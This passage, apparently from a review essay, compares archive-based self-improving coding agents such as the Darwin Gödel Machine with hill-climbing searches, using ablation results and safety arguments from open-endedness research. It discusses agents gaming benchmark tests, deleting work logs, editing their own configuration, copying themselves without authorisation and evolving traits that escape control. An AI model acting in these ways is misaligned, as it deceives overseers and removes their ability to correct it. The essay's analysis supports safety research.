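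### Novelty search as even sampling

The results of novelty search may be predictable in one respect. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run the method behaves like a uniform random search of the behaviour space, where each point represents one way of behaving. They checked their model against a classic novelty-search experiment.

The reason lies in how the algorithm measures novelty. It describes each candidate's behaviour as a point x and takes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ1 to μk, among the current population and the archive of earlier candidates:

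ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ1) + … + dist(x, μk)) / k

Candidates in sparsely visited areas have high values of ρ, so the algorithm selects them as parents. Their offspring tend to fill those areas, which lowers ρ there, and the search moves elsewhere. If this continues long enough, no area the search can reach stays sparsely visited.

In a maze task, a robot's behaviour can be defined as the place where it ends up. If one divides the floor into 100 equal cells, about 1% of the robots should eventually finish in each. With 300 independent draws from this even spread, the chance that a particular cell remains empty is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An observer could therefore forecast the whole collection of robots quite well, but where any single robot will finish is as uncertain as possible, because an even spread has the highest entropy of any distribution over the cells.

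The even spread that novelty search produces does not depend on where the search started. Hill-climbers that start from different candidates may end on different peaks, so over a very long run novelty search could produce a more repeatable collection than hill-climbing. But this repeatability only supports the prediction that every reachable behaviour will eventually appear, including any harmful ones.

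Individual steps may become harder to predict while the overall spread of behaviours stabilises. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran novelty search on a toy problem, a maze robot and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. For each candidate, they generated many extra offspring and measured how much of the behaviour space these reached and how evenly. Both measures rose and stayed high, even after the search had reached the edges of the space, so novelty search came to favour parents whose offspring behave in many different ways. Such a parent is a poor guide to how its offspring will behave, whereas a terrain's ancestors in POET were a good guide to its features.

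In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) tested a simplified version of novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space. In every set-up with a separate population, the archive stopped expanding within 500 generations and only filled in the region it already occupied. This contradicts the common description of novelty search as a process that keeps diverging. The settings may have contributed, because a typical mutation moved a point only about half the distance from its neighbours required to enter the archive.

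In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) expect a search with a memory to do better than uniform random sampling, because it can avoid places it has already visited. They also show that the task quickly becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. When they drew a small ball around each archived point, the balls filled an estimated 43% of the space in two dimensions, 21% in three and 0.5% in six. The best possible packing in six dimensions fills 37%.

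Even sampling of the behaviour space is therefore most plausible when the space is small and bounded and the search can run for a long time. A maze robot meets these conditions much better than a coding agent does.

| Assumption | Maze robot | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The search selects for novelty alone | yes | no, it uses the benchmark score and the number of working children |
| There is a measure of distance between behaviours | distance between final positions | none, so the designers would have to choose one |
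| The reachable behaviours have limits | the walls of the maze | a benchmark has finitely many outcomes, but behaviour elsewhere has no obvious limit |
| The same candidate always behaves in the same way | yes, with a fixed maze and starting point | no, because the model's output varies |
| The run is long enough to fill the space | about 200,000 offspring for 2,500 cells | 80 iterations |

The maze figures come from experiments by Doncieux and colleagues and amount to 80 offspring per cell, which is as many attempts as the Darwin Gödel Machine made in its entire run.

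Designers could change the selection rule and run the search for longer, but choosing a behaviour space is harder. Doncieux and colleagues point out that a robot's final orientation would be a bad description of its behaviour in a maze, since the robot could produce every orientation by turning on the spot. The search would then spread evenly over the chosen space without exploring the maze. More generally, *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the exploration and diversity novelty search achieves depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that an excessively detailed description can draw the search towards behaviours unrelated to the task. Yet in *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) expect that complex real-world problems will need behaviour spaces with more dimensions, and that straight-line distance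 may not suit them.

One could describe a coding agent's behaviour by which of 60 benchmark tasks it solves, and measure the distance between two agents by the number of tasks on which their results differ. This gives 2^60 possible patterns, or about 10^18. If agents were spread evenly over all of them, more than 99% would solve between 20 and 40 tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, with a success rate of 20%, would be very unusual. Many patterns are presumably out of reach, since an agent that solves the hardest tasks will seldom fail all the easy ones. To forecast the spread, one would need to know which patterns agents can reach, and that is much of what the search is supposed to find out. Even a correct forecast would cover only which tasks agents solve, so it would not distinguish an agent that deletes the logs of its work from one that solves the same tasks and keeps them.

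## The safety arguments of open-endedness researchers, and the replies

Forecasting an agent's benchmark results does not show whether the agent is safe. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether designers can control a creative search well enough to make its products safe. Lehman had helped invent novelty search, and Clune later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine.

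### Indirect control

Ecoffet and colleagues compare open-ended search with directed search, in which the search optimises a formula that designers write to express what they want. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers want, which includes not causing harm), the explicit incentive (what the search rewards) and agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn). The first two columns of examples below follow their paper, and the last applies their terms to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

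| | Image classifier | Biological evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | accurate classification | beneficial general intelligence, if we imagine that evolution had a designer | safe agents that are good at coding |
| Explicit incentive | accuracy on labelled images | survival and reproduction | a high benchmark score and few working children |
| Agent incentives | none, since it is not an agent | hunger, sexual desire and other drives | whatever the model and its instructions lead the agent to pursue |

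Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. In directed search, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of what the designers want.
2. In open-ended search, it is a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something the designers want.
3. Indirect influence of this kind is harder to use for control.
4. If the search produces agents that learn, they may also acquire aims that differ from the explicit incentive.
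5. Safety may therefore be harder to achieve in open-ended search than in directed search.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. They claim only that safety "may" be harder, and they offer few confident recommendations.

This argument depends mainly on the lack of a direct goal and does not involve archives. It applies only weakly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose designers want agents that can fix bugs and reward them for doing so. The goal is still partly indirect, because the designers also want agents that are good at modifying themselves, which the benchmark does not measure separately. The point about agents acquiring their own aims applies equally to a hill-climber that produces learning agents.

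Ecoffet and colleagues also consider whether prediction might be hopeless because small changes early in a search can have large effects much later. They think there may still be regularities that designers could exploit, and they find mixed evidence in biology. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But people also released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads caused ecological havoc without solving it. The fox breeders could choose the parents of every generation, while nobody could control the toads' breeding after their release. This suggests that designers who cannot foresee what a search will produce may still be able to shape the results if they control reproduction.

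A proposed experiment would measure how much a search's outcome depends on chance. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, continue it in several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. An archive makes the search easy to copy because it already holds all the agents needed to continue. In the invented search with versions A to E, researchers could copy the run just after it finds C and count how many copies reach E within ten more iterations. They could then run the same test on a hill-climber to get the comparison that the theoretical arguments lack.

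### When the goal is fixed

One reply is that search with a fixed goal also produces surprises. Ecoffet and colleagues make this point themselves, with the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. They also discuss a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over the planet's resources to make more. In both cases the machine pursues its goal successfully, but the goal leaves out something people care about.

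Ecoffet and colleagues think a loose connection between the search's incentive and the agents' aims may even be desirable. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people also came to value justice, love and intellectual life, and the researchers argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from going beyond evolution's incentive. An agent that can question a badly chosen goal might be safer than one tied to it. But evolution is only one example, and the same looseness also has bad effects. The researchers point out that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, because drives that once helped people survive no longer fit their surroundings.

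This reply shows that replacing an archive with a fixed score would not make a search safe, but an archive may still add risks of its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine has both an archive and a fixed benchmark, so its agents can surprise people by exploiting the benchmark score as well as by descending from ancestors that looked unpromising.

The archive also changes what happens to an agent that exploits the score. Suppose an honest agent scores 45% and another scores 55% by gaming the tests. A hill-climber would always build on the cheating agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule would pick it 62% of the time if these were the only two candidates and had the same number of working children. If an honest agent then reached 65%, the hill-climber would abandon the cheating agent, but the archive rule would still pick it 43% of the time in a choice between those two, again with equal numbers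 of working children. The archive therefore makes a cheating agent less likely to dominate the search, but makes the search more likely to keep building on it after a higher-scoring agent appears.

### Unpredictable results and expiring safety checks

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should deal with the safety of open-ended agents before anyone deploys them. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. A 2025 version already covered unpredictable results, the trade-off between creativity and control, and the problem of keeping a changing system aligned with human values. In the 2026 version, they add incidents involving OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent that can edit its own instructions. They also write in the abstract that the challenges "differ qualitatively" from those of task-bounded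 or static models.

Sheth and colleagues start from the definition of open-endedness that requires results to be both novel and learnable. Their argument about unpredictability has these steps:

1. By definition, an open-ended system keeps producing results that are harder to predict from what an observer knew at any earlier time.
2. Some of its possible results are dangerous, such as discoveries that help people make harmful biological agents.
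3. It is difficult to assess the safety of results that one cannot foresee.
4. An observer at the start therefore has difficulty telling whether the later results will be safe.

The first step applies only to open-ended systems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly open-ended. The third step has important exceptions, because an observer can sometimes bound results without predicting them. For example, no patch can send data over the internet from a computer with no network connection.

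Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If the reward is fixed, an observer has some reason to expect behaviour that earns a high reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark similarly gives an observer some reason to expect high-scoring agents, because agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. But an observer can expect a high reward without knowing how the system will earn it, as with the vacuum cleaner that punctures its bag.

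Their argument about safety checks over time is more useful for thinking about self-improving agents. They define the estimated risk of a future result A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here h(A) is the harm the result would do, and M_t is what the observer has learned from the first t results. The result is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no greater than a threshold ε. A check fails to cover the future if there is a nearer result A_t′ and a later result A_t* such that

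R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose an observer has studied ten versions of an agent and wants at most a 1% chance that a version deletes its logs. The observer estimates the chance at 0.2% for version 11 and 5% for version 60. Approving version 11 therefore gives little reason to approve version 60.

In this example, however, the observer can already see after version 10 that version 60 will need another check, because both estimates use the same knowledge, M_10. The formula therefore describes a risk that the observer has foreseen. It leaves out a worse case, in which the observer estimates the risk of version 60 at 0.5% and is badly wrong, though Sheth and colleagues clearly worry about such mistakes.

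The argument about expiring checks applies to any system that changes after someone has checked it, whether or not novelty or an archive is involved. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment. In one of their own examples, an OpenClaw agent used neither an archive nor a search over versions when it scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file.

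A search with an archive needs more checking. In hill-climbing, only the best agent can become the next parent, so a reviewer can concentrate on that one. In a search with 40 working agents in its archive, almost any of them can be next, including one that nobody has looked at for 30 iterations. But the archive also keeps the last version that passed a check, so the designers can go back to it.

Sheth and colleagues support the claim of a qualitative difference by comparing open-ended AI with conventional systems that have fixed objectives, bounded tasks and little change after training. The Darwin Gödel Machine has features of both. It has a fixed benchmark and ran for only 80 iterations, but its agents' code changed throughout the run. Sheth and colleagues also describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, and expect partly adaptive systems to show some of the same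 risks in weaker form. For self-improving agents with a fixed benchmark, the evidence therefore supports a difference of degree more than a difference in kind.

### Creativity, control and a search for safer agents

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the conflict between creativity and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The first society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include better weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues use the comparison to show how hard it is to design a system that gets most of the benefits at little risk.

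Sheth and colleagues are less tentative. They argue that a search without explicit guidance can find solutions nobody could have specified, but that the lack of guidance makes it hard to steer. Guidance that works early may stop working as the agent and its environment change. They describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

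They do not prove this, and "necessarily" is too strong. A trade-off of this kind holds among the best possible designs, where a gain in one respect means a loss in another, but a badly designed system can often improve in all three respects. Suppose a search wastes half its time testing agents that delete their own files. A quick check that rejects those agents would make the search faster and safer, and leave more time for new ideas.

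Another reply is that designers can use the same kind of search to look for safer agents. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster built an evolutionary search over scaffolds that connect several language models or agents into one system. In its "blue" mode, the search looked for scaffolds that were both safe and capable, and it raised performance on safety benchmarks by 79.4% on average while capability scores stayed the same or improved. In its "red" mode, it found scaffolds that were vulnerable to attack while also optimising their capability.

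*AgentBreeder* is good evidence that a search can improve capability without reducing safety. It is weaker evidence about the three-way trade-off, because its results concern safety and capability rather than speed and novelty. The search relied on explicit benchmarks, so its success is little evidence about a search without goals, where designers have no safety score to add to the others. Agents can also learn to exploit a safety benchmark, like the dirt count in the vacuum cleaner example.

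Sheth and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that open-ended methods can make AI systems more robust by generating difficult tests for them. They accept that this benefit is important but argue that the risks still need to be analysed, because the mechanism that finds useful variations can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The red mode of *AgentBreeder* supports their argument.

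A safety score also comes too late to prevent harm that an agent does while the search is testing it. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good candidates without ever running catastrophic ones. They suggest testing this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour. The designers would label some kinds as wanted and others as unwanted, and the search would succeed if it found excellent examples of the wanted kinds without ever discovering a high-scoring example of an unwanted kind. In an easier version, novelty search would have to find as many new ways as possible for a robot to move, without ever running one that makes it crash into a wall.

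This would be difficult with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it tests whether a child agent works by running it. A hill-climber that tests its candidates has the same problem. An archive makes a difference only after an agent has been run, when the search may return to one whose dangerous behaviour did not affect its score.

### Reproducing a run and tracing its results

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace:

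1. Small differences early in a run can grow into large ones.
2. Researchers often cannot recreate the internal states and the feedback from the environment that led to a result.
3. If they change one thing and run the system again, later changes obscure its effect.
4. It is therefore hard to reproduce a result or identify its cause, which weakens oversight.

One reply is that an archive leaves a record people can inspect. The researcher He, for example, inspected the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. Researchers can use such a record to trace how a result came about, even though Sheth and colleagues are right that nobody could expect to get the same run again.

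The archive can also help researchers find what caused a behaviour, because it stores both parent and child, which usually differ by a single proposed change. If the child deletes logs and the parent doesn't, researchers can run both many times on the same tasks to check whether the difference is real, then undo parts of the change until the behaviour stops. This avoids much of the problem that Sheth and colleagues describe, because researchers don't have to repeat all the later steps of the search.

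Comparing a parent agent with its child works less well when several changes cause a behaviour together. Suppose one modification gives an agent permission to delete files and another, ten generations later, tells it to tidy up after each task. Comparing the last parent and child would identify only the instruction to tidy up, although the earlier permission is just as necessary. Researchers could find the joint cause by testing combinations of changes, but the number of combinations doubles with each modification in the lineage, reaching 1,024 after ten, and many of these may not run.

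People can read 80 proposals, but Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that searches for programs, needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. Nobody would read that many records, so people would have to rely on software to select the important ones.

Robeyns and colleagues' greedy search keeps such records too. The reply therefore supports keeping good records and shows that an archive-based search can be easy to inspect, but it gives no reason to think that choosing parents from an archive makes a search more traceable than a hill-climber that keeps the same records.

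### Breeders and ecosystems

The examples of tame foxes and cane toads suggested that much depends on who controls reproduction. The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make this question central to *Evolvable AI* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

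Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, is an example of an ecosystem. Small programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Müller and colleagues' argument is roughly this:

1. In an ecosystem, the variants that reproduce most successfully become common, whatever people would prefer.
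2. This reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.
3. Some current methods are moving AI towards open-ended evolution.
4. AI may therefore develop dangerous traits, possibly long before it matches human intelligence.

They name the Darwin Gödel Machine as one of the methods "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, so this is still breeding. A comparison with crops and Tierra supports his view.

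| | Crop breeding | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | mutation and crossing | a language model's edits | mutation |
| What makes the copies | the breeder's planting | the search program | the programs themselves |
| What determines reproduction | traits the breeder wants | benchmark score and number of working children | competition for memory and processing time |

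The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles crop breeding in the last two rows, which concern control. Its archive is like a seed bank, from which a breeder can replant an old variety while still controlling what is planted. Müller and colleagues' argument about ecosystems therefore does not apply to the machine as Zhang and colleagues ran it, though it would if agents could start copies of themselves outside the search program.

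Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding may fail to keep AI under control. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which did not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system evade control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

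Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. After decades of improvement, chess programs are far better than any human player but no harder to control. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence automatically brings a desire for power. But chess is a poor test of whether ability makes escape easier, since a chess program only chooses moves. A coding agent can edit files and run commands, and the skills that raise its score could also help it get around restrictions. Selection can also favour a trick that raises an agent's score even if the agent has no desire to escape.

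Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that fails catastrophically on one task in 1,000, at random, has a 94% chance of getting through 60 tasks without such a failure. Even with 200 tasks, the most that any agent attempted in the main SWE-bench run, the chance is 82%.

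Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting for visible traits without understanding what produces them involves some risk, but replies that dog breeders did this for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genetics. However, a badly bred dog can do only limited damage, and a rare failure in one dog does not immediately appear in thousands of copies. Reviewers of self-improving agents can at least read the scaffold's code, which breeders could not do with genes, though they cannot read a frozen model's weights in the same way. The argument about rare failures applies to any AI system that people judge mainly by testing it, with or without an archive.

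Both sides agree that AI that reproduces without human supervision is dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, calls it a potentially grave danger to human societies, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how close current systems are to reproducing in this way. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They say this ability makes a transition to an ecosystem possible, even though the ability did not evolve.

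Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. For a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, one could measure how often agents start a copy that the search program did not request, or change their own chance of becoming a parent by means other than solving tasks, and a hill-climber would need the same tests.

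## Experiments that compare archives with hill-climbing

Researchers usually compare search methods by their scores. To find out which method is more predictable, they would also have to run each one several times under the same conditions and see how much the results differ. Self-improving agents are expensive to run, so most comparisons use a single run of each method.

### A robot in a maze

The classic comparison used simulated robots and took little enough computing to repeat many times. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a robot through a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Objective-driven search rewarded a robot for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, while novelty search rewarded it for finishing somewhere earlier robots had not. In the harder of their two mazes, the real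 route first led away from the goal and there were dead ends close to it, so a robot following the objective tended to get stuck in one.

Each method had 40 runs. In the hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 runs, objective-driven search in three, and choosing parents at random in four, so the objective was no better than no guidance. In the easier maze, novelty search and objective-driven search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts.

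Dropping the objective did not make success harder to predict. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, and objective-driven search failed in 37 of 40. These rates would not have helped anyone predict the route or the network a run would produce.

The result also depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places to stop outside the maze. Novelty search then rarely reached the goal and had no clear advantage. Later studies found that an overly detailed description of behaviour can also misdirect the search.

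The maze experiment mainly compares two kinds of reward. Novelty search used its archive only to measure how new a behaviour was, and took parents from the current population. The objective-driven method also had a population, so it was not a strict hill-climber. The experiment is good evidence that stepping stones can score badly on the current objective, but it doesn't test the Darwin Gödel Machine's method of branching from an archive.

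### Removing parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Two of the ablations change how the system chooses the next parent. A third keeps the archive but has the first agent make every edit, so improved agents never use their new skills to make the next one.

| Version | Next parent | Who makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
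|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | archive rule | the parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice | best agent so far | the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest-only search | newest working agent | the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed editor | archive rule | the first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. Greedy selection (hill-climbing) achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on each benchmark. Search from only the latest agent gained three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

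These figures separate two benefits of an archive. Replacing latest-only search with greedy choice let the machine abandon bad changes and raised the score by about 16 points on each benchmark. Replacing greedy choice with the archive rule also let it build on weaker agents, and added another 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. If these runs are typical, most of the gap between latest-only search and the full system does not come from stepping stones. An archive alone was also not enough, since the version with a fixed editor did slightly worse than the hill-climber.

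The gaps are less impressive when counted in tasks. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 of 50 tasks and the greedy version solved 15. The greedy version's 39.7% on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because it doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200. It could be 23 of the 58 tasks in the logs that He studied, or an average of several runs. With 58 tasks, chance variation in testing could easily account for several points of the 10-point gap.

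Zhang and colleagues estimate that a SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 with either latest-only search or a fixed editor. All three versions ran for 80 iterations, but 51.3% of the full system's attempts produced a working agent, against 32.5% for each of the cheaper versions. The full system therefore produced about 41 working agents against 26, so more of its agents went on to the expensive later tests.

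With equal budgets, the cheaper versions could have run for roughly twice as long. The extra iterations might not have helped much, because the fixed editor's gains tapered off early and latest-only search made little progress at any point. But the comparison gave each version 80 iterations, and the results might differ if each had $22,000 to spend.

Only the full system on Polyglot was run more than once. Its three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each run used 50 tasks, the individual scores must have been 38%, 42% and 42%, so all three solved at least four more tasks than the single greedy run. This is fairly good evidence that the archive improved performance on Polyglot.

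The comparison doesn't show whether the archive made the score more or less predictable, because it includes only one greedy run, and measuring the spread would take several. Hill-climbing runs might all get stuck in the same place and have a spread smaller than 2.3 points, or they might get stuck in very different places and have a larger one.

Results are steady from run to run partly because each run reports its best agent. If 40 agents had independent scores from the same bell curve, the highest score would vary only about half as much between runs as a single agent's. This is a rough guide, because real agents inherit most of their code and so their scores are not independent. It also applies to a hill-climber's best agent. The best score also tends to be too high, because an agent can come first partly by luck. The best Polyglot agent fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks to 30.7% on the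 full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%.

### Five runs of each method

*Hyperagents* tests repeatability better. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 iterations each, and the agents in each run worked on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn from them. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward and were finally tested on making it raise its body as high as possible.

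The table gives the median score on the final test, followed by a 95% interval.

| Version | Archive | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hyperagents system | yes | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Latest-only search | no | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Fixed editor | yes | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | yes | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
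| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | yes | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |

The full system has a much narrower interval than latest-only search. On paper review, the interval is 0.160 wide for the full system and 0.560 for latest-only search, and on robotics the widths are 0.081 and 0.348. This appears to contradict the idea that archives make results less predictable.

With only five runs, these intervals have a simple meaning. Zhang and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws five scores from the original five, allowing repeats, and takes the median of each draw. The median equals the lowest original score whenever that score comes up at least three times, which has a probability of

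10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The usual method cuts off 2.5% of the medians at each end. The lowest score makes up 5.8% of the medians, so some of those remain after the cut, and the same is true of the highest score. If the researchers used this method, each interval runs from the worst of the five runs to the best.

In that case, all five runs of the full system beat all five latest-only runs on both kinds of task. If the archive made no difference, the chance that the full system's runs would take the top five places on one kind of task is 1 in 252. This is strong evidence that the archive version performs better than latest-only search, but it is not evidence about hill-climbing, because no version in the table always continues from the best agent.

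If a sixth run is like the first five and exact ties are unlikely, it has a two-in-three chance of scoring between their lowest and highest scores. For the full system on paper review, that range is 0.590 to 0.750. The five runs do not show how far outside this range a sixth could score.

Comparing the widths is harder because many of the scores are at the minimum. The first agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were not in the required format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure, not a sign that the model cannot judge papers. Random guessing would get about half the papers right, so a run's score can rise from 0.0 to around 0.5 once an agent uses the correct format, even if it is no better at reviewing.

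The median of 0.0 for latest-only search means that at least three of its five runs ended at zero, while the best reached 0.560. This range probably depends more on whether a run learned the format than on how well it learned to judge papers. The joint set-up makes this worse, because an agent that failed a short preliminary test on either kind of task received zeros for the remaining training tasks of both kinds.

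An archive does not guarantee a narrow spread either. The original Darwin Gödel Machine has one, and its paper-review scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.510, almost as widely as those of latest-only search. A narrow spread can also result from consistent failure. When Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, every run of one method with an archive and a fixed editor failed, giving a median of 0.0 and an interval from 0.0 to 0.0.

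Robotics is a somewhat better test, since most versions scored above zero. Latest-only search still had at least one run at 0.0, and its best run scored 0.348, the same as the standard reward function used for comparison. The full system, with its archive, beat that score in all five runs and nearly always got the robot to jump, while other versions often only made it stand tall.

The full system solved 15 to 19 of the 50 training tasks (30% to 38%) in its five runs on Polyglot, where no formatting problem kept scores at zero. Together with the three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, these results suggest that archive-based search gives fairly repeatable scores on Polyglot.

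### Hill-climbers among the newer systems

In some comparisons from 2026, methods that always build on the best agent did better than one might expect from the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of improving agents that run on a frozen model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tests used a set of coding tasks and a set of simulated banking tasks, and started from two scaffolds, MiniSWE and Codex.

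The Hyperagents method draws parents from an archive, whereas A-Evolve picks the agent with the highest validation score. Wang and colleagues built a revised version of A-Evolve called AGE, which selects agents the same way except for how it breaks ties. AGE also diagnoses failures and makes edits differently, and it can accept a cheaper agent with an equal score. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved over eight attempts.

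| Tasks and scaffold | First agent | A-Evolve (greedy) | Hyperagents (archive) | AGE (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 26.3 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Banking, Codex | 30.3 | 28.1 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Coding, MiniSWE | 65.9 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 |
| Coding, Codex | 69.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 |

The archive method beat one hill-climber in three of the four settings and lost to the other in all four. Each entry comes from a single search, and three of the four gaps between Hyperagents and AGE are under 1.5 points, so the order could easily change in another run. But the two hill-climbers' scores differ by as much as 10 points, even though they choose parents in almost the same way. This suggests that how a system diagnoses problems and edits its code matters at least as much as how it chooses the next parent.

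Agents with similar scores can also have different abilities. All sixteen agents from the four existing methods could solve some tasks that the first agent never solved in eight attempts, and had lost the ability to solve others. In one banking run, the Hyperagents method raised the average by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing 10. Someone who forecast the average correctly could still be wrong about which tasks the agent would solve, whether or not the search had an archive.

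Wang and colleagues then tested hill-climbing's assumption that the best agent is the best one to improve. In each setting they took four evolved agents, produced three children from each by the same procedure, and measured the children's average improvement. The highest-scoring agent never produced the largest average improvement. This fits the stepping-stone argument, but an agent picked at random from the four would also have a 32% chance of failing to do so in all four settings. A high-scoring agent also has less room to improve and may owe part of its score to luck.

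The existing selection rules, which use only training or validation scores, chose the most improvable parent 9% to 18% of the time on banking tasks and 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 25% expected by chance. Current scores were therefore misleading for banking but useful for coding, which is a reason to expect archives to help more on some tasks than on others.

A system can also do well without an archive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELITE, which never tests its agents on benchmark tasks during the search. In each generation, ELITE proposes seven changes to the current agent, implements each one separately, and combines the compatible ones in a new version. If that version passes basic checks that it runs properly, it becomes the next parent, however it would score on the benchmark. This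 makes ELITE a form of latest-only search.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an archive system that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, reached 88.3%. These are averages over three runs of each method with the same model, and the three methods differ by less than two tasks. On two other benchmarks not used in the search, ELITE's agents improved on the first agent by 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the agents from both archive systems scored within about one point of it.

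The comparison was unequal. ELITE made about 80 modifications per run and the Darwin Gödel Machine only about 25, though the Darwin Gödel Machine also ran its agents on 810 benchmark tasks during each search. ELITE also considers several alternatives before adopting a new version, which the latest-only version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did not do. The latest-only version's poor results therefore don't show that a search without an archive must fail.

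In the first step of one ELITE run, six of the seven trial versions would have scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, but the seventh would have scored 3.3%. A search that tried only one change at a time might have continued from the broken version. Ren and colleagues also tried testing all seven on 30 tasks and continuing from the best one, which is close to hill-climbing. This reached 91.7%, higher than either archive system, though in a single run. Trying several changes from the same parent can protect a search from one bad edit. An archive can do this too, but it also makes older agents available as parents.

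### How much archive runs differ

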